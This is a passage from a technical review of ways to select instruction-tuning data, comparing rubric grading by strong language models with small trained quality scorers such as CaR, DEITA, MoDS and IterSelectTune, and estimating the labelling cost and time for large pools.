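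DataMaster first finds examples in the right field, removes unsuitable ones with simple rules such as length limits, and ranks the rest by signals from the model that it is selecting for. The strong model then writes the rubric and grades what remains. For one mathematics request, it gave mathematical relevance a weight of 0.35, logical rigour 0.30, instruction following 0.20 and educational value 0.15. It scores each criterion from 1 to 5, so an example with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 receives:

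0.35 × 5 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 = 4.2

The model grades examples listwise, in batches of ten, with instructions to compare them and use the whole scale. Each example is therefore compared with nine others without a separate call for every pair. However, scores may not be comparable across batches, since a mediocre example can look good beside nine bad ones.

The group tested DataMaster on six pools covering mathematics, medicine and code, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In all 18 combinations of pool and model, training on the 10,000 examples it selected produced a better model than training on 10,000 random ones, by 3.5 to 9.9 percentage points. DataMaster also beat every fixed selection method in 16 combinations and the full pool in 12. Most of the benchmarks have definite answers or run the model's code, so their scores do not depend on a judge model that might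 share the grader's preferences.

Grading seems to account for part of the gain. In four combinations the group examined more closely, adding the final grading stage produced the best score in 16 of 18 benchmark results. However, the experiments do not compare a tailored rubric with a fixed one or include AlpaGasus as a baseline.

A study of programming agents, which write and test code over many steps, gives some support for task-specific criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes how the study graded records of the agents' work for desirable behaviour. Choosing training examples by these grades worked significantly better than choosing them by the final test score alone, which does not show how an agent reached its solution.

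### Selection with labellers from 2026

The AlpaGasus and TACOS results are dated because they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GIP, although published in 2026, also used an older model, GPT-4o, for its labels. Tied scores are still a problem with newer models, but the size of the gains in these papers is a poor guide to what a current labeller would achieve.

DataMaster offers some of the best newer evidence, partly because it includes a comparison with Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7. Zhou, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Code the same requests and selection budget and let it decide how to choose the examples in a single pass. Its selections beat random ones in all 18 combinations. DataMaster beat Claude Code in 14 of them, so a well-designed procedure may matter as much as the model behind it. The group had told Claude Code to keep costs down, and letting it spend more might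 have narrowed the gap.

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 on examples that combine images and text. Each agent chose 10,000 of 665,000 examples, and all four significantly outperformed random selection across eight benchmarks. The agents had ten rounds to revise their approach, so their advantage reflects repeated attempts as well as good initial judgement. They could also write a general selection rule instead of grading every example.

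Other developers combine several graders. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated setting for psychiatric consultations, used five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to score each case from 1 to 5. It kept the assessments as training data only when enough models gave the same score. Scores of 1 and 5 were scarce, so it also rewrote some cases to be clearly worse or better and had the models check them.

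Developers also use models to filter large training sets. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an openly released model for mathematics and search, compares the same base model tuned on three versions of a data pool. The strictest filter kept about 1.1 million examples, 45% fewer than the version without model-based filtering, and raised the average score on six benchmarks from 67.78 to 68.83. The comparison did not include a random subset of the same size, so the gain could come partly from training on fewer examples.

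AlpaGasus's method also remains competitive in some settings. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026) compares five ways to select synthetic data for African languages. AlpaGasus's method produced the best average score on the target tasks, 0.202 against 0.167 for a naive baseline. Another method selected more labels that a judge model accepted as correct, but scored only 0.163. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) similarly reports that changes to the grading procedure affect both the accuracy of a model's judgements and their usefulness for training, but not always in the same direction.

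## Quality labels from a small trained scorer

With a learned scorer, neither people nor a strong model has to grade the whole pool. Learned scorers differ in where their labels come from, what they learn to predict and how large they are. Four methods from 2023 and 2024 cover most of this range. Ge and colleagues developed CaR (Clustering and Ranking), and Liu and colleagues developed DEITA. *MoDS* (Du, Zong and Zhang, 2023) reuses a public reward model, and *IterSelectTune* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier.

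| Method | Source of the labels | What the scorer predicts | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaR | Language experts' revisions | A score that is higher for revised text | 550 million |
| DEITA | ChatGPT's grades for sets of variants | The grade | 7 billion |
| MoDS | People's preferences between responses | A reward score | About 400 million |
| IterSelectTune | GPT-4's comparisons with the base model's answers | The probability that a request is hard | About 110 million |

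### How a scorer learns from labels

When the labels are grades, the scorer is commonly trained to minimize the squared error, (prediction − grade)². If the grade is 4, a prediction of 3.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a prediction of 2 gives 4. When the labels are categories, such as hard and easy, the scorer outputs a probability for each, and training raises the probability of the correct one.

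A reward model learns from comparisons. It gives a score r(x, y) to a response y for an instruction x. If y₁ is the response that the labeller preferred and y₂ is the other one, the usual loss is:

loss = − log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the labeller prefers y₁. Suppose people prefer "Good luck" to "Good chance" as a translation of "Bonne chance", and the model scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the probability is about 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

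The reward model's pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same instruction. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so the model could add ten points to every response for one instruction without changing the loss. Data selection, however, compares responses to different instructions, which this loss does not train directly. The scores may still be roughly comparable because the model applies the same weights to every text, but the loss does not guarantee it.

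A scorer learns the standards of whoever supplied its labels. Training on many labels can average out random errors, but the scorer will learn any consistent bias. CaR's scorer, for example, probably learned the experts' preference for fuller answers. A method that makes no calls to a strong model during selection can still depend on one for its standards, as DEITA and IterSelectTune do.

### CaR and the expert revisions

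CaR adapts a technique from machine translation, where small models estimate translation quality so that people know which translations to edit. Its scorer is built on XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual model designed for analyzing text rather than generating it.

Ge and colleagues tried two scorer designs on the 2,541 pairs of original and revised examples, using 80% for training and the rest for validation and testing. The first learned to place the expert's response closer to the instruction than the original response. It did not use the experts' corrections to the inputs. The second read the instruction, input and response as one text and output a score, and was trained with squared error. They adopted the second design because it picked the expert version in 84% of the test pairs, compared with 72% for the first.

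Selection from Alpaca then takes four steps:

1. The scorer grades all 52,002 examples.
2. The 1,000 with the highest scores go into the training set.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the whole pool by embedding. The number of clusters is √(n ÷ 2), which gives 161 for Alpaca.
4. The best example in each cluster joins the set unless it is already there.

The result is 1,017 examples, or 1.96% of the pool. Since the 161 cluster winners added only 17 new examples, the other 144 must already have been in the top 1,000. On this pool, CaR is therefore very close to taking the highest-scoring examples. The group reports that the extra examples improved the tuned model, but a gain from 17 examples could easily be noise. In an early experiment, taking 10, 20 or 30 examples from every cluster without adding the overall top 1,000 gave lower winning scores, perhaps because it included more weak examples.

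The table gives win rates for 7-billion-parameter models. PandaLM, the small open judge model, compared each model's answers with the reference answers from four test sets.

| Training data | PandaLM set | Vicuna set | CoachLM set | Self-Instruct set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 54.1% | 11.3% | 32.7% | 42.9% |
| AlpaGasus selection | 54.1% | 13.8% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| CaR selection | 70.6% | 27.5% | 37.3% | 61.9% |

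At 13 and 30 billion parameters, CaR also had the highest win rate on every set. GPT-4 compared the CaR and Alpaca models on the same 652 instructions. At 7 billion parameters, CaR won 223 comparisons, tied 276 and lost 153, for a winning score of 1.11. The two larger CaR models both scored 1.17.

The AlpaGasus comparison changes both the labeller and the amount of data, because AlpaGasus keeps about 9,000 examples. Models tuned on 1,017 random examples did worse than those tuned on all of Alpaca, so using less data was not an advantage alone. When the group tuned models on the top 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 42,000 examples by score, performance was close to its best at 1,000 and generally fell as lower-scored examples were added. This is fairly good evidence that the scores carry information about training value, at least for Alpaca. The scorer did not help on a cleaner version of Alpaca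 with responses by GPT-4.

CaR also worked on a mixed pool of 181,253 examples that included Dolly and LIMA. A model tuned on the 50,000 examples it selected had a winning score of 1.50 against the Self-Instruct reference answers, compared with 1.35 for a model tuned on the whole pool.

### DEITA and the ranked variants

DEITA trains two scorers, one for the quality of a response and one for the complexity of an instruction. To get quality labels, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve the response in each of their 2,000 Alpaca examples by making it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed. They did this five times, which gave six versions of each response, including the original. They then put all six in one prompt and asked ChatGPT to rank and score them. The quality scorer learned to predict these scores from the instruction and response.

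The complexity labels come from applying the same procedure to instructions. ChatGPT made each instruction harder five times by adding constraints, asking for more depth, replacing general ideas with specific ones or requiring more reasoning steps. For a conversation with several turns, the scorer grades each turn and adds up the scores.

Grading the variants together separates them much better than grading them one at a time. For example, one Alpaca instruction asks for the title of a book about a political movement in the 1940s. ChatGPT gave four variants of the response 4.5 each when it graded them separately, but 2, 3, 4 and 5 when it ranked them together.

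These finer labels are not necessarily more accurate. The book responses grew from one sentence to a long paragraph, mostly through general praise of the book. The last two versions also dropped the first part of the title, "A Matter of Resistance", and still received the highest scores. A scorer trained on such labels may learn to give higher scores for length and elaboration than for correctness.

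To test the scorers, Liu and colleagues selected 6,000 examples from each of their two pools, tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them and evaluated it on MT-Bench. ChatGPT was too expensive to run on every example, so it graded a random 50,000 from each pool. The trained scorer also selected from a pool of 50,000, which makes the comparison fair.

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Strong pool | Uneven pool |
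|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT's direct quality grades, 50,000 examples | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| DEITA's quality scorer, 50,000 examples | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| DEITA's quality scorer, whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Longest responses, whole pool | 5.94 | 5.65 |

ChatGPT's direct grades did worse than random selection on both pools, whereas the scorer trained on ChatGPT's rankings did better than the direct grades on both. This was possible because the scorer learned from side-by-side rankings of 12,000 responses, which were finer than the direct grades. The six responses in each set answered the same instruction, so the scorer had a good chance to learn which features of a response raised its score. It could then apply this to single examples without seeing any variants.

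The difference in criteria is another possible explanation. The direct prompt asked only about accuracy, while the variants also differed in helpfulness and detail. The uneven pool contains many recast language-processing tasks with short answers, and a correct one-word answer can earn full marks for accuracy while teaching a model little about conversation. The group did not train a scorer on ChatGPT's direct grades, which would have helped separate the effect of ranking from that of the criteria.

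The scorer's advantage over random selection depended heavily on how many examples it could choose from. With 50,000 examples from the strong pool, the advantage was a negligible 0.01 points. With the full 300,000, it was 0.35 points, because the scorer could keep the best 2% instead of the best 12%. Much of the practical benefit of a small scorer therefore comes from needing little enough compute to score every example.

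On the uneven pool, choosing the longest responses gave 5.65, almost the same as the scorer's 5.67. On the strong pool, the scorer beat choosing by length by 0.25, so it had learned something besides length. But a good part of its success on uneven data may come from filtering out very short answers.

The complexity scorer gave similar results. Selecting data with it from the 50,000-example pools gave scores of 5.73 and 5.29, compared with 5.16 and 4.87 for selecting by ChatGPT's direct complexity grades. On the strong pool, the scorer's result was still below random selection, but it rose to 6.27 when the scorer could select from the whole pool.

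The full DEITA method multiplies the two scores, so an example with quality 4 and complexity 4 (a product of 16) ranks above one with 6 and 2 (a product of 12). The diversity step then goes through the examples in ranked order. A model tuned on 6,000 examples selected this way from the strong pool scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for the random baseline. Four researchers also compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred DEITA's answers in 34% of cases and the random baseline's in 23%, and found no significant difference in 43%.

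The gap was larger with newer base models. With 10,000 examples and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, DEITA scored 6.79 and random selection scored 5.78. With Mistral 7B, the scores were 7.32 and 5.89.

### MoDS and a ready-made reward model

Du and colleagues used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, already trained on several collections of human feedback, instead of training their own scorer. Among the few Alpaca examples they show, a clear one-sentence definition of economics scored 6.44. An answer of 11 to the sum of 2³ and 3², which is 17, scored −3.09. A response to a request to give the design team a task only reported that the team had been given the task, and it scored −0.006.

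MoDS keeps Alpaca examples that score above 0, which removes the last two. It then applies two more tests, which the group calls coverage and necessity:

1. **Coverage.** An algorithm builds a varied starting set by repeatedly adding the example whose instruction is farthest, by embedding, from everything chosen so far. For Alpaca it stops at 500.
2. **Necessity.** The group tunes the base model on these 500 examples and has it answer every instruction that passed the quality filter. The same reward model scores the new answers. An instruction is necessary if the answer scores below a threshold, because the model cannot yet handle it well.
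3. **Final set.** The coverage algorithm picks 500 of the necessary examples. The group adds them to the starting set and tunes the original base model on all 1,000.

The same scorer thus judges first whether the existing response is good enough to learn from, and later whether the model still needs to learn it. An example passes both tests when the pool contains a good answer that the model can't yet produce. The second test adapts the selection to a particular base model, which neither CaR nor DEITA does.

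The group compared MoDS with selection by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), using LLaMA 2 7B as the base model. GPT-4 compared each tuned model's responses to 1,030 instructions with those of the full-Alpaca model. The IFD model, tuned on about 2,600 examples, had 618 wins, 238 ties and 174 losses, for a winning score of 1.43. MoDS did slightly worse with 1,000 examples, scoring 1.39 (589 wins, 255 ties and 186 losses), and better with 2,000, scoring 1.48 (644 wins, 235 ties and 151 losses).

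The coverage and necessity tests both seem to help. On a mixed pool of about 214,000 examples, the coverage algorithm gave a much better model than random choice among the examples that had passed the quality filter. Training on 1,000 starting examples and 3,000 necessary ones also worked better than training on 4,000 chosen for coverage alone, and adding more than 3,000 necessary examples brought little further improvement. But none of the experiments removed the quality filter or compared MoDS with random examples from the whole pool, so they show little about how much the reward model's quality labels help.

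### IterSelectTune and the hard requests

IterSelectTune compares each response in the pool with what the base model would write. It treats the example as hard and worth keeping if the response is at least as good, and as easy otherwise.

Answering this directly for 120,000 examples would require the base model to answer every instruction and GPT-4 to compare every pair of answers. Song and colleagues instead trained a classifier on BERT, a small and much older language model, to predict the verdict from the instruction. They did so in rounds:

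1. Clustering picks a varied 10,000 examples from the pool.
2. The current scorer chooses the 400 that look hardest. In the first round the choice is random.
3. LLaMA 2 7B answers these 400 instructions, and GPT-4 scores its answers against the ones in the pool.
4. The classifier trains on the verdicts, and the next round begins.

Training stopped when the classifier agreed with GPT-4 on more than 95% of held-out examples, which took four rounds and 1,600 comparisons. The score used for selection also takes into account how similar an instruction is to those that GPT-4 has already found hard:

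score = 0.7 × probability of being hard + 0.3 × highest similarity to a known hard instruction

An instruction with a probability of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 therefore scores 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81.

The classifier's accuracy rose from 81.2% in the first round to 96.9% in the last. This rise is less impressive given that GPT-4 labelled 338 of the first 400 examples hard and 381 of the last 400, so a classifier that labelled everything hard would have been right about 85% of the time on the first batch and 95% on the last. Almost any sensible response could beat LLaMA 2 7B's answers, because the model had not yet been tuned to follow instructions. The classifier also does not take the response in the pool as input, so it cannot detect when a particular response is bad.

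A model tuned on the selected 20% of the pool still scored higher on MT-Bench (5.23) than one tuned on a random 20% (4.73) or on all the data (4.82). Clustering without the scores gave 4.88, the scores without clustering gave 4.99, and training the classifier in one round gave 5.07. Each part apparently contributed, although some of these differences are small for a test with 80 questions.

Training on the selected data instead of the full pool helped stronger base models less. It raised MT-Bench scores by 0.41 points with LLaMA 2 7B, 0.12 with LLaMA 2 13B and 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B. The group did not report a random baseline for the two stronger models.

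### CrowdSelect and the answers of 19 models

A reward score for one response mixes up the difficulty of the instruction with the skill of the model that answered it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, separate the two by looking at many answers to the same instruction. Their pool has 100,000 instructions, each with answers from 19 models and scores from reward models. They compute three quantities for every instruction:

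- Difficulty is the average reward score with its sign reversed, so it is high when most models answer badly.
- Separability is the variance of the scores, which is high when some models do well and others do not.
- Stability measures how closely the ranking of the answers follows the size of the models within each family, such as Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5.

Suppose four models score 1, 1, 9 and 9 on one instruction and all score 5 on another. Both instructions average 5, so they are equally difficult. The variance is 16 for the first and 0 for the second, so only the first separates strong models from weak ones.

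CrowdSelect converts the three quantities to a common scale and adds them with weights of 1, 1 and 2. It then takes the best instructions from each of ten clusters until it has 1,000, and pairs each with the answer that received the highest reward score. The quality label thus influences which instructions are selected and determines which response is paired with each.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B scored 7.10 on MT-Bench after further tuning on CrowdSelect's examples and 6.36 after tuning on random ones. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the scores were 85.5 and 74.8. CrowdSelect's advantage on MT-Bench was smaller for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, which scored 7.14 before further tuning, 7.13 with CrowdSelect's examples and 6.79 with random ones. CrowdSelect therefore avoided most of the drop seen with random examples but did not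 improve on the original model's score.

Part of the gain comes from better answers, since the random baseline used an answer picked at random from the 19. With the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, random instructions with random answers scored 4.41 on MT-Bench, while CrowdSelect's instructions scored 4.61 with random answers and 5.13 with the best answers. Choosing the answer therefore accounted for roughly 0.5 of the 0.7-point improvement. The reported results may also overstate the method's performance, because Li and colleagues tried nine combinations of weights on the same two tests they used to report it. For the instruction-tuned Llama, MT-Bench scores ranged from 6.63 to 7.10 across these combinations.

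The same experiments compared direct grading with reward models. The group had DeepSeek grade the examples with the AlpaGasus prompt, then tuned the instruction-tuned Llama with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Tuning on the 1,000 examples with the highest grades gave an MT-Bench score of 6.41, and the 1,000 with the lowest gave 6.63, so the grades did not help identify better training data. When the largest of three reward models scored the examples, the top 1,000 gave 6.94 and the bottom 1,000 gave 3.79.

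Random examples gave 6.33 in this setting. Across the three reward models, the highest-scored examples gave results 0.2 to 0.6 points higher, while the lowest-scored ones gave results 2.3 to 2.5 points lower. The reward models were much better at finding harmful examples than exceptionally good ones, which is a reason to use them to remove the lowest-scored examples from a pool.

### Scorers in use in 2026

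Many current scorers come from work on pretraining data. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) lists several among methods that score each example separately. It describes QuRating, which is trained on pairwise comparisons and gives separate scores for writing style, required expertise, facts and educational value, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which was trained on Llama 3's labels of educational value. These scorers take little compute to run, but they do not directly measure the quality of a response, because a text can be educational without answering the instruction it is paired with.

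*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a family of Portuguese language models whose developers trained scorers specifically for instruction data. They had a language model label 500,000 interactions, about 40 times as many as DEITA used, and tuned Qwen3 4B on the labels. One version of the scorer outputs a number from 1 to 5, and the other writes a score with a short reason. They used the scorers to filter a large Portuguese instruction set.

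Another approach uses less compute and leaves the small model untuned. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that small models write poor grades when prompted, although their internal states may contain the information needed for good ones. Their system, INSPECTOR, tries to read the grade from those states.

The group had Llama 3 8B answer mathematics and science questions, and DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. They balanced the data across grades, which typically left fewer than 100 examples per grade. They gave the same grading prompts to models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the numbers computed inside each layer. They then trained a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict DeepSeek-V3's grade from these numbers. Because the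 small model doesn't have to write out a grade, it processes each example only once.

The group then used the classifier, INSPECTOR, to filter reasoning examples for tuning Llama 2 7B Chat. The resulting models were about as good as those tuned on data filtered by DeepSeek-V3 itself. Both methods generally beat random selection, though the results fluctuated in the middle of the tested range. INSPECTOR was trained on grades that DeepSeek gave to one answer at a time, whereas DEITA's scorer was trained on ChatGPT's side-by-side rankings and did better than ChatGPT's direct grades. The two studies used different data and models, but together they suggest that DEITA's advantage came from how ChatGPT produced the labels, and that training a small model on them mainly made it possible to extend them to the whole pool.

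## Expense, speed and access

A strong model charges for every label, while a small scorer costs more to set up and then grades almost for free. Which is cheaper depends on the size of the pool and on costs that papers often leave out. A simple formula covers the main ones:

total cost = F + c × n + t × k

A developer pays a fixed cost F whatever the size of the pool. It covers writing the guideline or rubric, obtaining seed labels (the labels a scorer learns from) and training the scorer. The pool has n examples, and each costs c to label. The developer keeps k examples, and tuning the model on each one costs t.

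### CaR's cost table

Ge and colleagues published one of the few cost comparisons, for tuning a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA on Alpaca. They calculated the cost of ChatGPT's grades from OpenAI's list price, and the cost of running their scorer and tuning the models from GPU rental prices.

| Training data | Selection | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | $0 | $733.35 | $733.35 |
| AlpaGasus selection | $12.66 | $104.18 | $116.84 |
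| CaR selection | $0.02 | $13.07 | $13.09 |

CaR's total cost is 11.2% of AlpaGasus's, a saving of $103.75. About 88% of that, or $91.11, comes from tuning on 1,017 examples instead of about 9,000. The other $12.64 comes from cheaper labels. If AlpaGasus had also kept about 1,000 examples, its total would have been roughly $26, or twice CaR's instead of nine times.

The table includes the costs of grading the pool and tuning the model, but not the cost of the expert revisions used to train CaR's scorer or, apparently, of the training itself. The experts had examined 6,000 pairs. If each pair took five minutes at $25 an hour, the work would have cost $12,500, nearly a thousand times the cost of grading Alpaca with ChatGPT. To recover that, a developer would have to use CaR instead of ChatGPT on about 990 pools of Alpaca's size. The revisions already existed when Ge and colleagues built CaR,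 but a developer who wanted an expert-trained scorer for a new field would have to pay for new ones.

Labels were cheap compared with training at this scale. Grading the examples with ChatGPT cost $12.66 and saved $629 in tuning costs, or 1.2 cents per example graded. Any labeller charging less than that per example would have recovered its cost. But a random subset of the same size would have saved as much, so the labels are worth buying only if they also lead to a better model.

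### When a scorer becomes cheaper than a strong model

Suppose a strong model and a learned scorer would keep the same number of examples. The training term t × k is then the same for both and drops out of the comparison. The scorer is cheaper when:

F(scorer) + c(scorer) × n < F(strong) + c(strong) × n

Solving for n gives the break-even pool size:

n* = (F(scorer) − F(strong)) ÷ (c(strong) − c(scorer))

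Both labellers need a rubric, so its cost cancels out. The difference in fixed cost is then the price of the seed labels plus the price of training the scorer. If the same strong model supplies the seed labels and running the scorer costs almost nothing, the formula becomes:

n* ≈ number of seed labels + (cost of training the scorer ÷ cost of one strong-model label)

With 10,000 seed labels, $50 of training and strong-model labels at one cent each, the break-even pool is 15,000 examples, because $50 would buy another 5,000 labels. Having the strong model grade everything is cheaper for any smaller pool.

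This calculation assumes that a rubric and a typical example take up 1,000 input tokens, and a score with a short reason takes up 100 output tokens. The prices in the table come from Anthropic's *Pricing* for the Claude models and from OpenAI's *Pricing* for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies halve these prices for batch processing, in which the developer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later.

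CaR's table suggests that running its scorer costs two cents for 52,002 examples, or about 38 cents per million. A scorer with 7 billion parameters, like DEITA's, is about 13 times as large and might cost $5 per million. The break-even figures below assume this larger scorer, $50 of computing to train it, and 10,000 seed labels from the strong model in the same row.

| Strong model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | One million labels, in batch | Break-even pool |
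|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $75 | 725,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $1,500 | 43,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $3,000 | 26,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $6,000 | 18,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $7,500 | 16,700 |

For Alpaca's 52,002 examples, a scorer would be cheaper than every model here except Haiku, but the sums are small. Opus could grade all of them for $156 and Haiku for about $4.

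The break-even point depends heavily on staff time. If an engineer takes one day to build and test the scorer, at $500, the break-even pool rises to about 194,000 examples against Opus and nearly 8 million against Haiku. Seed labels from people raise it further. At two minutes per label and $25 an hour, 10,000 labels cost $8,333, and the scorer becomes cheaper than Opus only above 2.8 million examples. With a smaller pool, such a scorer would not save money, but a developer might still want it because it applies human standards.

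An alternative to training a scorer on an expensive model's labels is to grade the pool directly with a cheap model. With seed labels from Opus, the scorer costs $80 to set up, so grading with Haiku is cheaper for pools of up to about 1.1 million examples. The choice also depends on whether the scorer imitates Opus more accurately than Haiku grades on its own.

Several details can change a strong model's bill:

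- **Reasoning.** A model that writes 1,000 output tokens before settling on a score, instead of 100, costs four times as much per label at any of the prices in the table.
- **Long rubrics.** A rubric of 5,000 tokens adds 2 cents to each Opus label at the standard price. Caching, which lets the provider reuse text it has already processed, cuts this to a tenth of a cent.
- **Token counts.** Claude models since version 4.7 split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones, according to Anthropic, so a lower price per token does not always mean a lower bill.

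### Human labels and repeated comparisons

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of human and model labels for a related task, marking unsupported passages in answers to factual questions. Using GPT-4o cost an estimated $535, or less than a cent for each of the about 70,000 answers that remained after filtering.

For comparison, an earlier dataset in which people marked the same kind of error is estimated to have cost roughly $3,000 for about 5,900 answers, or 50 cents each. Two annotators read each answer. They had relevant degrees and earned $25 an hour. Human labels therefore cost more than 60 times as much per answer, even with annotators working quickly. The 50-cent figure is only a rough estimate because the actual spending on the earlier dataset was not reported.

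The figure for GPT-4o may be too high. Rykov and colleagues used prices of $4 and $16 per million input and output tokens, whereas OpenAI lists the model at $2.50 and $10. At the listed prices, the same work would cost about $334, or $167 at batch rates.

Pairwise comparison costs more than single grading, especially when a developer repeats each comparison to reduce bias. *MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as one of four raters for 300,000 pairs of English web documents. The documents were for pretraining, so the job was much larger than choosing instruction data. GPT-4o compared each pair several times in each order. If each pair needed three requests in each order, at 1,200 input tokens per request, the input would total 2.16 billion tokens. At today's prices, that input would cost $5,400, or $2,700 in batch, and the output would be extra. A single request per pair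 would cost a sixth as much.

MuRating used these comparisons to train a small scorer because its pool held 1.5 trillion English tokens and 3 trillion in 17 other languages. Reading all of that once would cost about $5.6 million with GPT-4o at batch prices, and about $225,000 even with Haiku. MuRating also extended its English labels to the other languages by translating the documents and assuming that the better document in a pair stayed better in every language. This avoided a new round of comparisons for each language, though the GPT-4o translations still cost money.

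Researchers can also save money by repeating fewer judgements. Song and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each pair of responses only once to make labels for their scorer. They showed half of the pairs in one order and half in the other, so that a preference for the first position would not consistently favour one side. Position bias could still make individual labels wrong, but the scorer was less likely to learn it. They had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders for the final evaluation of their tuned models, where each verdict counted directly.

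### Time for a million examples

People need about 33,000 hours to label a million examples once at two minutes each. A hundred annotators working 30 hours a week would take eleven weeks and together earn $833,000 at $25 an hour. Two labels per example would double the time and the cost. Difficult material takes longer. OpenAI's contractors spent 50 minutes on each piece of code they reviewed, and at that rate a million examples would take 833,000 hours.

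A strong model's speed depends mostly on the provider's rate limit, the amount of work that a customer may send per minute. The shortest possible time is:

time = total tokens ÷ tokens allowed per minute

A million examples at 1,100 tokens each make 1.1 billion tokens, which would take just over nine hours to process at a limit of 2 million tokens per minute and nearly four days at 200,000. These limits are illustrative, since actual limits vary by customer. Anthropic has three standard tiers, called Start, Build and Scale, and negotiates higher limits with large customers. Providers may also limit the number of requests. At 1,000 requests per minute, a million separate gradings would take almost 17 hours however short they were, so grading ten examples in one request can save time as well as money.

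Batch processing suits this work because nobody is waiting for any single grade. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists a batch service that returns answers within 24 hours at half the usual price. Batching is less useful for methods that work in rounds. IterSelectTune, for example, needs GPT-4's verdicts on 400 examples before it can choose the next 400, so its four rounds could take up to four days in batch.

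Anthropic also sells a fast mode, which produces output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, but it cannot be combined with the batch discount. It is a poor fit for a large pool, where the number of requests running at once usually matters more than the speed of each answer.

CaR's cost table gives a rough idea of how fast a small scorer runs. It lists two cents for grading Alpaca, which would pay for 36 to 72 seconds on a graphics processor rented at $1 to $2 an hour. That implies 700 to 1,400 examples per second, or a million in 12 to 23 minutes. A scorer 13 times as large might take two and a half to five hours to grade a million examples on the same machine, though the work is easy to split between machines. These estimates depend on a rounded bill and an assumed rental price, so a developer should time the scorer on a few thousand examples before relying on them.

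Selection methods that use the model being tuned also take time. Song and colleagues point out that scoring examples by instruction-following difficulty requires running the base model on the whole pool. Their method, IterSelectTune, runs the base model on only the 1,600 instructions sent to GPT-4, just over 1% of their pool of 120,000 examples, and leaves the rest to a much smaller classifier.

### The claim that strong models are too expensive

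Papers that propose small scorers often justify them by the cost of a strong model. Song and colleagues called it "cost-prohibitive" to have GPT-4 compare responses for their whole pool. The closest model OpenAI lists is an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, priced at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices and 1,100 tokens per comparison, all 120,000 comparisons would have cost about $1,560, and the 1,600 they used would have cost $21. The larger sum might well have been too much for a university group. The same 120,000 comparisons would now cost $360 with Claude Opus 5.5 in batch, or $9 with Haiku 5.5.

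Roodman and Bye (2026) measured this kind of change more systematically for the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold per year, and slowed to 4.7-fold per year two years later.

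None of the five benchmarks measures how well a model grades training data, so the 13-fold figure may not carry over exactly. Prices for models suited to grading have also fallen quickly. OpenAI designed *GPT-5.6 Luna* for cheap, high-volume work. A post on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, shows that Luna's price fell by 80% on July 30, 2026. A million labels that would have cost $1,600 before the cut cost $320 after it. The same labels cost $150 with Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, at OpenAI's standard list prices.

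A million labels would cost $36,000 with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at its list price, compared with $150 with Haiku 5.5 without the batch discount. The price fell 240-fold in three and a half years, or nearly fivefold per year. This comparison assumes that Haiku 5.5 grades at least as well as the old GPT-4 did, which seems likely and which a developer could easily test on a few hundred examples.

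The price of the best available model has not fallen in the same way. GPT-6 Astra costs as much per input token as GPT-4 Turbo and more per output token. A developer who always grades with the newest and largest model will benefit little from the 13-fold fall in price, and may pay more if the model reasons at length before each score. Developers save money by choosing a smaller model that grades well enough.

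For ordinary instruction-tuning pools, cost is no longer a good reason to avoid strong models. Anthropic's minimum purchase is $5, which buys about 66,000 Haiku labels in batch, more than enough to label all of Alpaca. Cost still matters when the pool has many millions of examples, when the model reasons at length before each grade, or when the method compares each example several times.

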